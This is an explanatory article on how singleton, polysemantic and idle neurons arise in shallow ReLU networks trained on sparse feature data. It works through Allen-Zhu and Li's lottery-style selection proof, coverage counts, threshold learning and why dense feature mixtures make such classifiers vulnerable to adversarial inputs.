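# Singleton neurons in shallow networks trained on sparse feature data

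## Sparse features, hidden neurons and what a singleton neuron is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which a training algorithm tunes on examples. In a two-layer network, the input feeds a row of hidden neurons, each of which computes one number, and the output adds those numbers up. After training, the hidden neurons often differ in what they respond to. Some, called singleton neurons, respond to a single property of the input, such as an edge at one angle in an image, and are inactive when it is absent. Others respond to several unrelated properties, and some never activate.

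The difference matters for interpreting a network from its internals, because a neuron that tracks one property has a clear meaning. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed to neurons of this kind in image models, such as curve detectors, and noted that they seem rare in large language models. Learning theorists also study these neurons, because they need to know what a trained network's hidden neurons have learned to prove that the network is accurate or that small changes to its input can fool it.

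### The network and its inputs

Write x for the input, a list of numbers, and m for the number of hidden neurons, known as the width. The network computes

f(x) = a_1 h_1(x) + … + a_m h_m(x), where h_i(x) = max(0, ⟨w_i, x⟩ − b_i).

Here w_i is the list of weights of neuron i, and ⟨w_i, x⟩ is its weighted input, the sum of the entries of x each multiplied by the matching weight. The neuron outputs zero if its weighted input is below the threshold b_i, and fires and outputs the excess if it is above. This rule is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The number a_i sets how much neuron i contributes to the network's output. Training by gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the network's error.

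Proofs usually simplify this setup. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) holds every a_i at 1 and raises the thresholds on a fixed schedule instead of learning them. It also pairs each neuron with a mirror image, so that the pair's output for −x is the negative of its output for x. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) uses the same mirrored neurons but drops the final sum and treats the m hidden values as the output.

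The inputs in both works come from a sparse coding model, which neuroscientists first proposed to describe the visual system. The model builds each input from a fixed stock of d features:

x = Mz + noise.

Each feature j has its own fixed direction M_j, which is one column of M. The number z_j is the strength of feature j in this input, and most entries of z are zero. For instance, an image patch might contain three edges out of thousands of possible ones. In the simplest version, all the directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

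Substituting this formula into the neuron's weighted input gives

⟨w_i, x⟩ = z_1⟨w_i, M_1⟩ + … + z_d⟨w_i, M_d⟩ + ⟨w_i, noise⟩.

Apart from the noise, a neuron's response to any input depends only on its threshold and its d feature weights, where ⟨w_i, M_j⟩ is neuron i's weight on feature j. The rest of the subject concerns how these weights grow.

The threshold lets a neuron detect its feature while ignoring most of the noise. Allen-Zhu and Li let about k features be present at a time and state their main results for k = d^0.36, which is about 28 when d = 10,000. Each present feature has a strength between 1/√k, or about 0.19, and 1. The noise vector can be as long as the signal vector, but it spreads over 10,000 directions, so it contributes only about 0.01 along any one of them. A neuron that points along M_j with a threshold near 0.1 will therefore fire when feature j is present and almost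 never because of this noise. A linear classifier has no thresholds, so it adds up all 10,000 noise terms, and their sum has a typical size of √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which is as large as the signal.

### Four features and three neurons

A small example shows the kinds of neuron that training can produce. Suppose there are four features, each either absent (z_j = 0) or present (z_j = 1), with no noise. The network has three neurons, each with a threshold of 0.5 and an output weight of 1.

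| Neuron | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Weight on feature 3 | Weight on feature 4 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | singleton |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | mixed |
| C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | idle |

When an input contains features 2 and 3, neuron A has a weighted input of 1.05 and outputs 0.55. Neurons B and C have weighted inputs of 0.10 and 0.15, so both output 0, and the network's output is 0.55. If feature 1 replaces feature 2, neuron A's weighted input drops to 0.10 and it outputs 0, while neuron B's weighted input rises to 0.85 and it outputs 0.35.

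Neuron A fires only when feature 2 is present, because its three small weights add up to just 0.15, too little to pass the threshold on their own. In networks with thousands of features, these small weights form what theorists call a dense mixture, and they interfere little with the signal as long as only a few features occur together.

Neuron B is harder to interpret. If strengths can vary, feature 4 at full strength and feature 1 at seven eighths strength both give it a weighted input of 0.70 and an output of 0.20. Neuron C cannot fire even when all four features are present, because its weights total 0.30. Feature 3 has no neuron of its own and only shifts the other neurons' outputs by 0.05. Coverage, the share of features with at least one singleton neuron, is one in four.

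### Feature sets and singleton neurons

The feature set of neuron i, written N_i, is the set of features on which the neuron has large weight after training. In the example, N_A = {2}, N_B = {1, 4} and N_C is empty. A singleton neuron is a neuron whose feature set contains exactly one feature.

The name comes from mathematics, where a singleton is a set with one element. Wen and Li write the condition as N_i = {j} and title one stage of their proof "Singletons Emerge". Allen-Zhu and Li write the same condition as |N_i| = 1. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses N_i for a neuron's dominant features, in a network that also has an attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine different parts of its input.

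The proofs rely on a gap between large and small weights that widens as the number of features grows. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, a singleton neuron ends up with a weight of order 1 on its own feature and of order k/d on each of the others, after rescaling and up to slowly varying factors. For the numbers above, these are about 1 and 0.003, so it is clear which weight is large. A real network of modest size may show no such gap, and then the experimenter has to choose a cut-off for what counts as "large".

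A neuron can also be classified by its weights or by when it fires. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on inputs from 25 clusters, where the correct output depended on a different direction in each cluster. They counted a neuron as specialised if its weights lay within about 26 degrees of the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and its relevant direction. About 16 per cent of the active ReLU neurons met this criterion. When they randomised the neurons' orientations as a control, almost none did.

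Neurons that were specialised by their weights did not always fire mainly on their own cluster. About two thirds of the specialised ReLU neurons had more than half of their activity on their own cluster. With GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, 78 per cent of the active neurons were specialised by their weights, but fewer than half of those fired mainly on their own cluster. This is possible because the coordinate that determines the output in one cluster also varies in all the others, where it is irrelevant, so a neuron with weight on that coordinate can fire there too.

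The same can happen with sparse features. If neuron A in the example had the same weights but a threshold of 0.04 instead of 0.5, it would fire on any of the four features. It would still be a singleton neuron, since the definition is based on weights, but it would be much less useful to someone who could see only when it fires.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron, such as neuron B, responds to several unrelated features. Sometimes this happens because the network has too few neurons. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, it must use overlapping directions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. But polysemantic neurons can also appear without superposition.

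Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of mixed neurons in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two neurons each represent one feature, and both feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features with a strength of about 0.71, but the directions remain at right angles, and rotating them back fully recovers both features. They also describe mixed neurons that arise by accident in networks with room for every feature. Random initial weights can point several features towards the same neuron, and training that favours sparse activity can then keep them together.

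Single neurons are worth studying, rather than directions in general, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Without a function that does this, one could rotate a layer, undo the rotation in the next layer and get the same output, so no individual neuron would be special. Elhage and colleagues describe a layer with such a function as having a privileged basis. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

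### How far the weights have to move

A neuron with random initial weights has a little weight on every feature. With d = 10,000, its largest weight is usually about four times the size of a typical weight, while the length of its weight vector is about 100 times that size. The angle between the weight vector and the feature it most resembles is therefore about 88 degrees. To become a singleton neuron, its weight vector has to turn through most of that angle.

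Neurons barely turn in the neural tangent kernel regime, a well-studied kind of training that theorists usually reach by making networks extremely wide. Each neuron's weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear approximation around its starting point. Wen and Li describe the result as linear regression on a feature map fixed by the random start. Such a network may fit its training data well, but its neurons keep their random mixtures. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, by contrast, the overall correlation between trained and initial weights vanishes as d grows. The size of the training steps can make a similar difference in practice. In the experiments of *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), small steps left the early and middle layers of deeper networks close to their random start. In two-layer networks that learned to imitate another small network, the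 neurons gathered along that network's directions only when the steps were large. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) gives exact equations for this distinction in two-layer networks, where a neuron can help fit the data by changing its coefficient, which leaves its direction alone, or by rotating. The relative speed of these two changes affects which neurons learn the feature and which become redundant.

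### When a small lead grows

Even when a neuron's weight vector is free to change direction, something has to turn it towards one feature rather than another. At the start, the neuron's weights on different features are nearly equal, for example 1.1 on one and 1.0 on another. Whether the larger weight comes to dominate depends on how the weights grow.

If both weights grow exponentially at the same rate, their ratio stays at 1.1, even if both become a million times larger. This happens in the first stage of Wen and Li's proof, where all thresholds are zero. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to itself times the average of z_j², which is the same for every feature. This stage raises the features as a group above the noise without changing their relative weights.

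If the two weights grow at different rates, the ratio between them changes. Suppose the leading weight grows as e^(1.1t) and the other as e^t. Their ratio is then multiplied by e^(0.1t), which is about 20 at time 30, so an initial ratio of 1.1 becomes about 22. Liao and colleagues analyse a real case of unequal rates, in which more frequent features grow faster.

However, unequal rates that come from the data favour the same features in every neuron, whatever its initial weights. If the feature that started at 1.0 had the faster rate, it would catch up by about time 0.95 and lead from then on. A network that relied only on these rates would tend to fill up with neurons for the most common feature. Different neurons can settle on different features only if one feature's lead within a neuron affects that neuron's rates.

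A growth law faster than exponential has this property. Take du/dt = u³, under which a weight's growth rate relative to its size is u², so a larger weight grows faster even in proportion. The solution from a starting value u_0 is

u(t) = u_0 / √(1 − 2u_0²t).

At time 0.41, the weight that started at 1.1 has reached about 12.5, and the one that started at 1.0 has reached about 2.4. The larger weight goes to infinity at time 0.413, when the other is still at 2.4. This happens because 1/u² falls at the same constant rate for both weights, so the difference between their values of 1/u² stays constant. If the weights start closer together, at 1.01 and 1.00, the smaller one grows further, to about 7, before the larger one goes to infinity. Real weights do not become infinite, because the gradient shrinks as the network's error falls.

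A threshold can produce a similar effect in each neuron separately, without a cubic law. Once Wen and Li raise the thresholds above zero, a neuron's weights grow only on inputs that make it fire. A feature with a large weight can make the neuron fire whenever it is present, so its weight keeps growing at close to its full rate. A feature with a small weight is often present when the neuron doesn't fire, so its weight grows more slowly.

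This kind of amplification can also occur without a neural network. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (2026) presents an algorithm for dictionary learning, the task of recovering the directions M_j from the inputs alone. The algorithm starts at random and repeatedly selects samples, and the analysis tracks the share of selected samples that contain each direction. One direction has a small initial advantage, which grows each round until the algorithm has isolated that direction.

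### Two meanings of "lottery"

If small initial leads decide the outcome, the random initial weights work like lottery tickets. Researchers often make this comparison, but they use it for two different claims.

The better-known claim is the lottery ticket hypothesis, from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). A subnetwork is what remains of a network after some of its connections are deleted. Under the hypothesis, a randomly initialised dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can be as accurate as the whole when trained alone from its original initial weights, in no more training steps. A "winning ticket" is such a subnetwork together with those initial weights. Frankle and Carbin looked for winning tickets by pruning trained networks and resetting the remaining weights to their initial values. They also made a separate conjecture, which they labelled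 untested, that gradient descent seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialised weights.

The other claim, the lottery picture, is that in a network that keeps all its connections, random initial weights determine which neurons specialise, and on what. Allen-Zhu and Li speak of a neuron "winning" a feature, and in the setting of their theorem each neuron's feature set depends only on the random initial weights. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) uses "winning" in the same sense in a proof step called "Neuron Lottery Winning". This step shows that, for neurons outside an initially favoured group, weights on the features in question stay near their initial scale throughout training, up to logarithmic factors.

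Neither claim implies the other. A pruned subnetwork could match the full network's accuracy without containing any singleton neurons, because the surviving connections might belong to neurons that mix features. And a network might contain many singleton neurons that would not have formed if they had been trained alone. All the neurons in a network learn from the same prediction error, so removing some changes the error that the others learn from.

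## Classifying sparse inputs: how initial weights decide which neurons specialise

In 2020 Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, for one kind of classification task on sparse inputs, a neuron's random initial weights determine which features it can end up with. They mainly wanted to explain why tiny changes to an input can fool an accurate network. To do that, they first had to work out what every hidden neuron learns, so their proof follows the neurons from the first training step.

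### The task and the network

The network has to sort inputs into two classes. The label of an input is

y = sign(w*_1 z_1 + … + w*_d z_d),

which is either +1 or −1. The coefficients w*_1, …, w*_d are fixed numbers of roughly the same size, and each strength z_j is as likely to be negative as positive. If every coefficient is 1 and an input contains one feature with strength 1 and another with strength −0.4, the sum is 0.6 and the label is +1.

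A single feature at full strength predicts the label well but not perfectly, because the other features together add a random amount with a typical size of about 1. If that amount roughly follows a bell curve, the label agrees with a full-strength feature about 84 per cent of the time, and with a feature of strength 0.19 only about 58 per cent of the time. A given feature is present in up to about k inputs in d, but at full strength in only roughly one in d.

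The network adds up the m mirrored pairs of neurons described earlier:

f(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(⟨w_i, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨w_i, x⟩ − b)].

Each pair has only one weight vector, so it counts as one neuron here. All neurons share the threshold b, and their output weights stay fixed at +1 and −1. Allen-Zhu and Li also add a little random noise to each weighted input, which smooths the corner in the ReLU and makes the proof easier.

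Training lowers the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which is small when the output is large and has the same sign as the label. The objective also includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually shrinks every weight by the same small proportion at each step. Allen-Zhu and Li add a cubic term, so that long weight vectors shrink proportionally faster than short ones.

The initial weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a very small standard deviation σ. The threshold starts at roughly σ√(2 ln d). Allen-Zhu and Li raise it on a fixed schedule, by the same small amount at every step, and stop just below 1/√k, the minimum strength of a present feature.

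### Lucky neurons

Since the feature directions are perpendicular, a neuron's d initial feature weights are independent. The chance that a squared weight exceeds a·σ² ln d is about d^(−a/2), ignoring slowly varying factors. For a = 2 this is about 1/d, so a typical neuron has around one weight near this level. The important cut-offs therefore lie close to 2 ln d.

Allen-Zhu and Li use two cut-offs, which they illustrate with 2.01σ² ln d and 2.02σ² ln d. A neuron is "potentially lucky" for feature j if its squared weight on j is above the lower cut-off. It is "surely lucky" for j if its squared weight on j is above the upper cut-off, its squared weights on all other features are below the lower cut-off, and its weight on j has the same sign as w*_j. The square of the starting threshold lies between the two cut-offs, so feature j alone can make a surely lucky neuron fire when it appears at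 full strength, and no other feature can do so alone.

They show that with slightly more neurons than features, m = d^(1+c) for a small constant c, every feature almost certainly has at least one surely lucky neuron. They also show that each feature has at most a small power of d potentially lucky neurons. In 2025, researchers reused this argument to study sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct their input using a few active neurons.

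### How the threshold separates the weights

Early in training, the change in neuron i's weight on feature j at each step is approximately

η × average of [½ · y · z_j · F_i(x)],

where η is the step size and F_i(x) is 1 if either half of the pair fires on input x and 0 otherwise.

The condition on the sign comes from the factor y · z_j. The average of this factor has the same sign as w*_j, so training pushes every neuron's weight on feature j in that direction. If a neuron starts with a large weight of the opposite sign, training moves that weight back towards zero. The output weights are fixed, so the neuron's output weight can't change from +1 to −1 to make the large initial weight useful.

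The selection itself comes from F_i. If the threshold were zero, the network would be linear, because ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. One half of each pair would fire on every input, and every neuron would receive the same push on each feature. The neurons would all drift towards the same mixture of all d features, whatever their initial weights. In this network, the differences between neurons grow only because of the threshold.

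With the threshold in place, large weights outgrow small ones, as in Wen and Li's proof. A surely lucky neuron fires on nearly every full-strength appearance of its feature with the favoured sign, and its mirror image fires on the opposite sign. The neuron's weight on that feature therefore grows by about η/d per step, while its other weights hardly grow. This growth doesn't speed up as the weight gets larger, as it does under the cubic law described earlier.

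The threshold also rises during this time, but slowly enough for the lucky weights to stay above it. In the proof, they grow at least 20 times as fast as the threshold. For example, when d = 1,000, the threshold starts at about 3.7σ. A neuron might have a weight of 4.0σ on one feature and 3.0σ on another, with the first growing 20 times as fast as the threshold and the second growing at a hundredth of the speed of the first. When the threshold has doubled to 7.4σ, the first weight has reached about 78σ and the second about 3.7σ. The second weight has therefore gone from about 80 per cent of the threshold to half of it.

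This also changes which inputs the neuron responds to. With 1,000 features and k = d^0.36, the weakest strength is about 0.29. At the start, the lucky feature at this strength adds only about 1.2 to the weighted input, far below the threshold. By the end of the example it adds about 23, so the neuron fires whenever the feature is present.

All of this happens while the network's accuracy is still around 50 per cent. The initial weights are so small that the output is close to zero for every input, and the loss stays near ln 2. This makes the proof manageable because the size of the error signal, which is the factor ½ in the formula, is almost identical for every input while the output is near zero. No neuron has yet changed the error that the others learn from, so each neuron's selection depends on its own initial weights and not on what the other neurons are doing.

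### Why a neuron keeps its feature

Eventually the weights become large enough to affect the output, and the error signal then varies from input to input. The neurons now influence one another, so an early lead could in principle disappear. Allen-Zhu and Li rule this out by tracking both the small and the large weights.

A neuron's small weights are unlikely to catch up. By this stage, the neuron fires on only about k of every d inputs, so a small weight gains at most about ηk/d² per step, while weight decay removes at least η/d times the weight. The two balance when the weight is about k/d, so it can't grow much larger. This gives the 0.003 quoted earlier for 10,000 features. Each leftover weight is tiny, but together they form the dense mixture that makes the network vulnerable to small changes in its input.

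When several neurons have the same feature, no one neuron grows at the expense of the rest. They all fire on nearly the same inputs, so they receive nearly the same push, and the cubic penalty shrinks longer weight vectors faster, which keeps the neurons within a constant factor of one another. They also cannot all lose the feature together. If their weights on it became small, the output would hardly respond to it, and the remaining error would again be correlated with that feature. Training would then push the weights back up at close to the original speed. The proof covers more training steps than any fixed power of d.

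### What the theorem guarantees

The resulting theorem describes every neuron in the trained network. Allen-Zhu and Li write its weight vector as

w_i = Σ_{j in N_i} α_ij w*_j M_j + Σ_{j not in N_i} β_ij w*_j M_j.

The feature set N_i contains a bounded number of features (O(1)), and the coefficients β_ij on all other features are at most about k/d. At least order d of the m neurons are singleton neurons, each with a large coefficient on its one feature.

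If m = d^(1+c), these d neurons make up only d^(−c) of the network, a fraction that goes to zero as d grows. The guarantee is enough for every feature to have a singleton neuron, but it doesn't imply that a typical neuron is one.

Most of the remaining neurons have an empty N_i and end up with only tiny weights, like neuron C in the earlier example. This is because the potentially lucky neurons for all features together are a vanishing fraction of m. The rest were potentially lucky but not surely lucky. Some started between the two cut-offs, some had the wrong sign, and some were above the lower cut-off on several features. The theorem does not determine their final weights on the features for which they were potentially lucky. For these neurons N_i is a list of candidates, and Allen-Zhu and Li call its components "allegedly large".

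The bound on the size of N_i is also looser than it appears from the notation. The proof allows up to 20/c features per neuron, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest thinking of c as 0.0001, which gives a limit of 200,000. This limit doesn't grow with d, but it places no restriction on a network with 10,000 features. With the same c, the network has d^0.0001 neurons per feature, which reaches two only when d is 2^10,000. However, Allen-Zhu and Li note that the proof extends to wider networks and that they kept the width low to simplify the notation.

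### A count for 1,000 features

The theorem gives no useful numbers for networks of ordinary size, so this example counts the lucky neurons directly. It uses d = 1,000 features, m = 10,000 neurons and a single cut-off of √(2 ln d), about 3.72 standard deviations. This is slightly simpler than Allen-Zhu and Li's version, where the cut-offs rise with the width.

The probability that a random weight is more than 3.72 standard deviations from zero, in either direction, is about 0.0002. Each neuron has 1,000 weights, so on average 0.2 of them exceed this cut-off. About 82 per cent of neurons therefore exceed it on no feature, 16 per cent on exactly one, and 2 per cent on two or more.

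For each feature, on average about two of the 10,000 neurons exceed the cut-off, and about one of these has the right sign. The actual number varies by chance. When the average is one, the probability of getting none is about e^(−1), so roughly 37 per cent of features have no suitable neuron. A surely lucky neuron must also exceed the cut-off on no other feature, and 44 per cent of features have no neuron that meets this stricter condition. Surely lucky neurons therefore cover only 56 per cent of features, although the network has ten neurons for every feature.

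More width raises coverage quickly:

| Neurons | Right-signed neurons per feature | Features with none | Features with none that is lucky for that feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 36.5% | 43.9% |
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| 50,000 | 5.0 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.1 | 0.004% | 0.03% |

A wider network has more lucky neurons, but the share that are lucky on exactly one feature stays at 16 per cent. In the widest network, the average feature has ten right-signed neurons, so most of the added neurons are either idle or duplicates.

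The height of the starting threshold matters just as much, because it influences how many neurons specialise. If it were 3.29 standard deviations instead of 3.72, about 37 per cent of neurons would exceed it on exactly one feature, but 26 per cent would exceed it on two or more and might become polysemantic. At 4.5 standard deviations, almost no neuron would exceed it on two or more features, but fewer than 1 per cent would exceed it at all, and only about 3 per cent of features would have a right-signed neuron.

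Many of the idle neurons result from this particular selection rule. In proofs for Gaussian inputs, which are not sparse, a neuron typically settles on the relevant direction in which its initial weight is largest, however small that weight is. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) explains informally how this can happen without a threshold. The proportional growth rate of a squared weight v² includes a term in v^(L−2), with L > 2, so the largest weight grows fastest even relative to its size.

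Under that rule no neuron is idle, and the remaining risk is that many neurons will learn the same directions and leave others uncovered. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (2024) treats this as a coupon-collector problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to get every item in a set. For k perpendicular directions, about ln k neurons per direction are enough, but no fixed number per direction guarantees that all of them are covered as k grows. Abedsoltan and colleagues have since proved a similar result for clustered inputs. With K clusters, K ln(K/p) neurons are enough for every cluster to get at least one with probability at least 1 − p. In their network, the output weights start at zero and training gives each one the correct sign, so no neurons are lost to the wrong sign.

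For 1,000 clusters and a 5 per cent risk of missing any, this formula gives about 9,900 neurons. The threshold rule requires about 98,000 neurons, counting both right-signed and wrong-signed ones, to cover 1,000 features at the same risk. It needs about ten times as many because 82 per cent of neurons have no weight above the cut-off, and half of the weights that do exceed it have the wrong sign.

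These figures describe the network before training, and training a network of this size would make them less clear-cut. The other features in an input contribute about σ to a neuron's weighted input, which is substantial compared with a threshold of 3.72σ. When its feature appears at full strength, a neuron with a weight of 3.9σ fires about 57 per cent of the time, and one with a weight of 3.5σ fires about 41 per cent of the time. Only the first is lucky, yet their weights initially grow at similar rates. Measured in σ, the gap between the two cut-offs widens only as √(ln d). For the gap between 2.01 and 2.02 to reach σ, d would need about 35,000 digits. The proof thus identifies a mechanism that becomes exact in the limit, but it can't be used to predict what happens to individual neurons near the cut-off in a network that anyone could train.

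### Would a network learn the threshold by itself?

The selection depends most on the assumption that the threshold rises, because the network is linear without a rising threshold. Allen-Zhu and Li defend this assumption with three arguments. First, they state that gradient descent would raise the threshold automatically if the noise contained large enough random spikes along individual feature directions, since a higher threshold would filter these out. They omit the proof because it would be much more complicated. Second, they argue that a rising threshold imitates ordinary training, in which neurons become active on fewer inputs over time, and they show this for a large image classifier. Third, they point out that a network with well-chosen thresholds is still vulnerable to small changes in its input. This supports their conclusion about robustness but is irrelevant to whether the lottery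 would take place with learned thresholds.

The evidence from the image classifier is indirect, since neurons can also become less active when their weights change. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) investigated the question more directly. They used sparse inputs with one active feature each, plus Gaussian noise. To keep the analysis simple, they gave the network the feature directions in advance and used gradient descent to adjust only three numbers: the shared threshold and the output weights for positive and negative inputs.

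In a simplified version of the training equations, they proved that the threshold stays close to zero if the step size is below 8π/d² and becomes substantial if it is above. With d = 200 features, the boundary is about 0.0006, and their experiments showed a sudden change near that value. Test accuracy also improved once the steps were large enough for the network to learn a threshold.

Gradient descent raises the threshold a little at every step as long as the sum of the two output weights isn't zero. When the steps are small, the sum moves smoothly to zero and the threshold stops rising almost immediately. When they are large, the sum repeatedly overshoots zero, so the threshold keeps rising throughout. Ahn and colleagues saw the same combination of an unsteady loss and a rising threshold when they trained a wide network that also had to learn the feature directions.

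This makes the hand-set schedule harder to regard as a harmless simplification, though it doesn't refute Allen-Zhu and Li's claim about learned thresholds, which concerns noise with spikes. Their theorem requires very small steps, and with Gaussian noise, small steps prevented the threshold from rising. Their mirrored neurons also have output weights of +1 and −1, which always sum to zero, so the mechanism that Ahn and colleagues found could not operate in that network.

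### Output weights, features and the size of the start

Fixing the output weights wastes lucky weights with the wrong sign. It also lets a neuron's initial direction decide its role, whereas direction alone no longer does so when the output weights can learn. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* demonstrates this with eight neurons that start out pointing in the same direction and contributing equally to the output. If the balance between input and output weights is the same in all eight, they learn equal shares of the single target feature. If one neuron has a much larger output weight and much smaller input weights, and the other seven have the reverse, that neuron initially changes direction about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It takes over the whole feature, and the others' contributions vanish. The inputs are Gaussian and the imbalance is extreme, but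 the result shows that which neurons specialise can depend on more than the hidden weights.

The assumption that features are perpendicular seems to matter less. Allen-Zhu and Li state that their results extend to features that overlap slightly, and they chose perpendicular ones partly to show that overlap doesn't cause the leftover weights. Abedsoltan and colleagues experimented on clustered inputs with 50 relevant directions in a space of only 20 dimensions, so the directions had to overlap. About 22 per cent of the active ReLU neurons still specialised in one cluster, compared with 16 per cent when the directions were perpendicular. When each cluster had three relevant directions, the figure was 24 per cent. The 16 per cent here matches the count above only by coincidence, because Abedsoltan and colleagues measured specialisation after training and used a different criterion.

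Equal importance matters more because, in the growth formula, the push on feature j is proportional to the feature's correlation with the label. If w*_j were zero, that correlation would be zero, and even a very large initial weight on the feature would not grow. If w*_j were small but not zero, the weight would grow slowly, and the rising threshold could overtake it. Allen-Zhu and Li avoid this by giving all the coefficients a similar size. They say that their theorems extend to other coefficients with more complicated notation, but a feature that barely affects the label would presumably need a slower threshold schedule or a neuron that happens to start with a larger weight on it.

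The tiny initial weights allow each neuron to be selected independently. More recently, in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose weights start at their usual size and whose output is far from zero from the beginning. The neurons still specialised, but by competing. Once the total squared weight in the network had settled, weights could grow in one place only if they shrank in another. Weight moved first from irrelevant directions to relevant ones, and then from neurons that mixed several relevant directions to neurons aligned with one. The proof uses slightly modified training and Gaussian inputs, so it doesn't carry over directly to sparse features. It does suggest that with ordinary initial weights, how a neuron develops depends on other neurons' weights as well as its own.

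### The AlexNet illustration

Allen-Zhu and Li also illustrate the lottery in a real network, the early image classifier AlexNet, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They present the way its features emerge from random initial weights as an example of the process in their proof. But nobody knows the true feature directions of photographs, so we can't list the surely lucky neurons in advance and check whether they won.

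Their measurements on AlexNet and on ResNet-34, a deeper image classifier, are consistent with the lottery picture but can't confirm it. For most neurons, the correlation between initial and trained weights was around 0.2 or less. A neuron in AlexNet's first layer has 363 weights. If it turned completely towards whichever of 363 perpendicular features best matched its initial weights, the correlation would be about 0.18. If it turned in a direction unrelated to its initial weights, the correlation would typically be about 0.05, which is also below 0.2.

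## The same classifier: traces of other features and adversarial inputs

A network with one pure singleton neuron per feature would classify these inputs accurately and withstand small deliberate changes to them. The networks in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem have singleton neurons for every feature and are accurate, yet such a change makes them misclassify the input almost every time. The cause is the dense mixture, the small weight each neuron has on all the other features.

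An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly after the worst possible change up to a given size.

The examples below use d = 10,000 features, k = 25 and label coefficients w*_j that all equal 1. With these values, each feature that is present has a strength of at least 1/√25 = 0.2, and the sum that decides the label is typically about 1 in size.

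### What a threshold protects against

A linear classifier adds up all 10,000 feature strengths. The first section showed that noise can defeat it, but a small adversarial change can defeat it even without noise. If an attacker lowers every feature strength by 0.0001, the sum falls by 1, which is enough to flip the label of a typical positive input. This change has a length of 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, while the input has a length of about 1. Allen-Zhu and Li show that no linear classifier can resist changes of this order of magnitude.

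Now suppose the classifier counts a feature only if its measured strength exceeds 0.1. The same attack affects only the 25 or so features that are present, so it lowers the sum by 0.0025. To lower the sum by 1, the attacker has to subtract 0.04 from each present feature, which requires a change of length 0.04 × √25 = 0.2, 20 times as long as before. No classifier could resist much more, because a change of this kind removes a large part of the signal. Singleton neurons with suitable thresholds could compute nearly the same function if their other weights were zero.

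### Why training adds a trace of every feature

The previous section explained why a neuron's leftover weights can't grow much beyond k/d, but not why they exist at all. If training pushed them up and down at random, the pushes would largely cancel and weight decay would remove the rest. The pushes don't cancel, because on average they favour one direction:

Mw* = w*_1 M_1 + … + w*_d M_d.

This direction contains every feature, with the sign that the feature has in the label. Leaving aside noise and weight decay, one training step changes ⟨w_i, Mw*⟩, neuron i's weight along this direction, by about

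η × average of [e(x) · F_i(x) · y · (w*_1 z_1 + … + w*_d z_d)].

Here e(x) is the error signal, which lies between 0 and 1, and F_i(x) again indicates whether the neuron fires. The label y is the sign of the sum in round brackets, so y times that sum is never negative. Every input on which the neuron fires therefore either pushes it towards Mw* or leaves it where it is.

The pushes towards the other features are small because the neuron rarely fires when they appear. Weight decay balances them at the k/d level derived earlier, which is 0.0025 here.

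None of this depends on the neuron's starting direction. A neuron that starts exactly on M_j still fires whenever feature j is present, and training moves it slightly towards all the other features. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that with further training, even this neuron would become a dense mixture of features.

The pushes would stop if the error signal vanished, but some inputs prevent this. When an input's sum is close to zero, reversing the signs of a few features can flip the label while hardly changing the network's output. The network can't classify both versions correctly with high confidence, so some error remains. Allen-Zhu and Li use such pairs to show that the average error signal stays large enough to maintain the mixture.

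A network without mixtures would also have a very low training loss, so the training objective does not rule it out. Gradient descent does not find it because each step follows whatever correlates with the label at that moment, even a direction that would be useless as a classifier on its own. Allen-Zhu and Li note that for some other data, such as well-behaved Gaussian clusters with linear labels, ordinary training finds the most robust classifier directly, but on other clustered inputs, networks become fragile because their neurons average features.

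### A worked example

After rescaling, a singleton neuron in the example has a weight of 1 on its own feature and about 0.0025 on each of the other 9,999. Together, the small weights form a vector of length 0.0025 × 100 = 0.25, which tilts the neuron about 14 degrees away from its feature and makes up about 6 per cent of the neuron's squared length.

On a clean input of length 1, the other features add 0.0025 times the sum of their strengths to the neuron's weighted input. Only about 25 of them are present, with mixed signs, so the sum is typically about 1 in size and shifts the weighted input by about 0.0025. This is negligible compared with the threshold, which is just under 0.2.

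A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over all the features changes each one by 0.01. If all these changes have the same sign as the neuron's small weights, they move the mixture term by 10,000 × 0.0025 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is 100 times as far as the clean input of the same length moves it.

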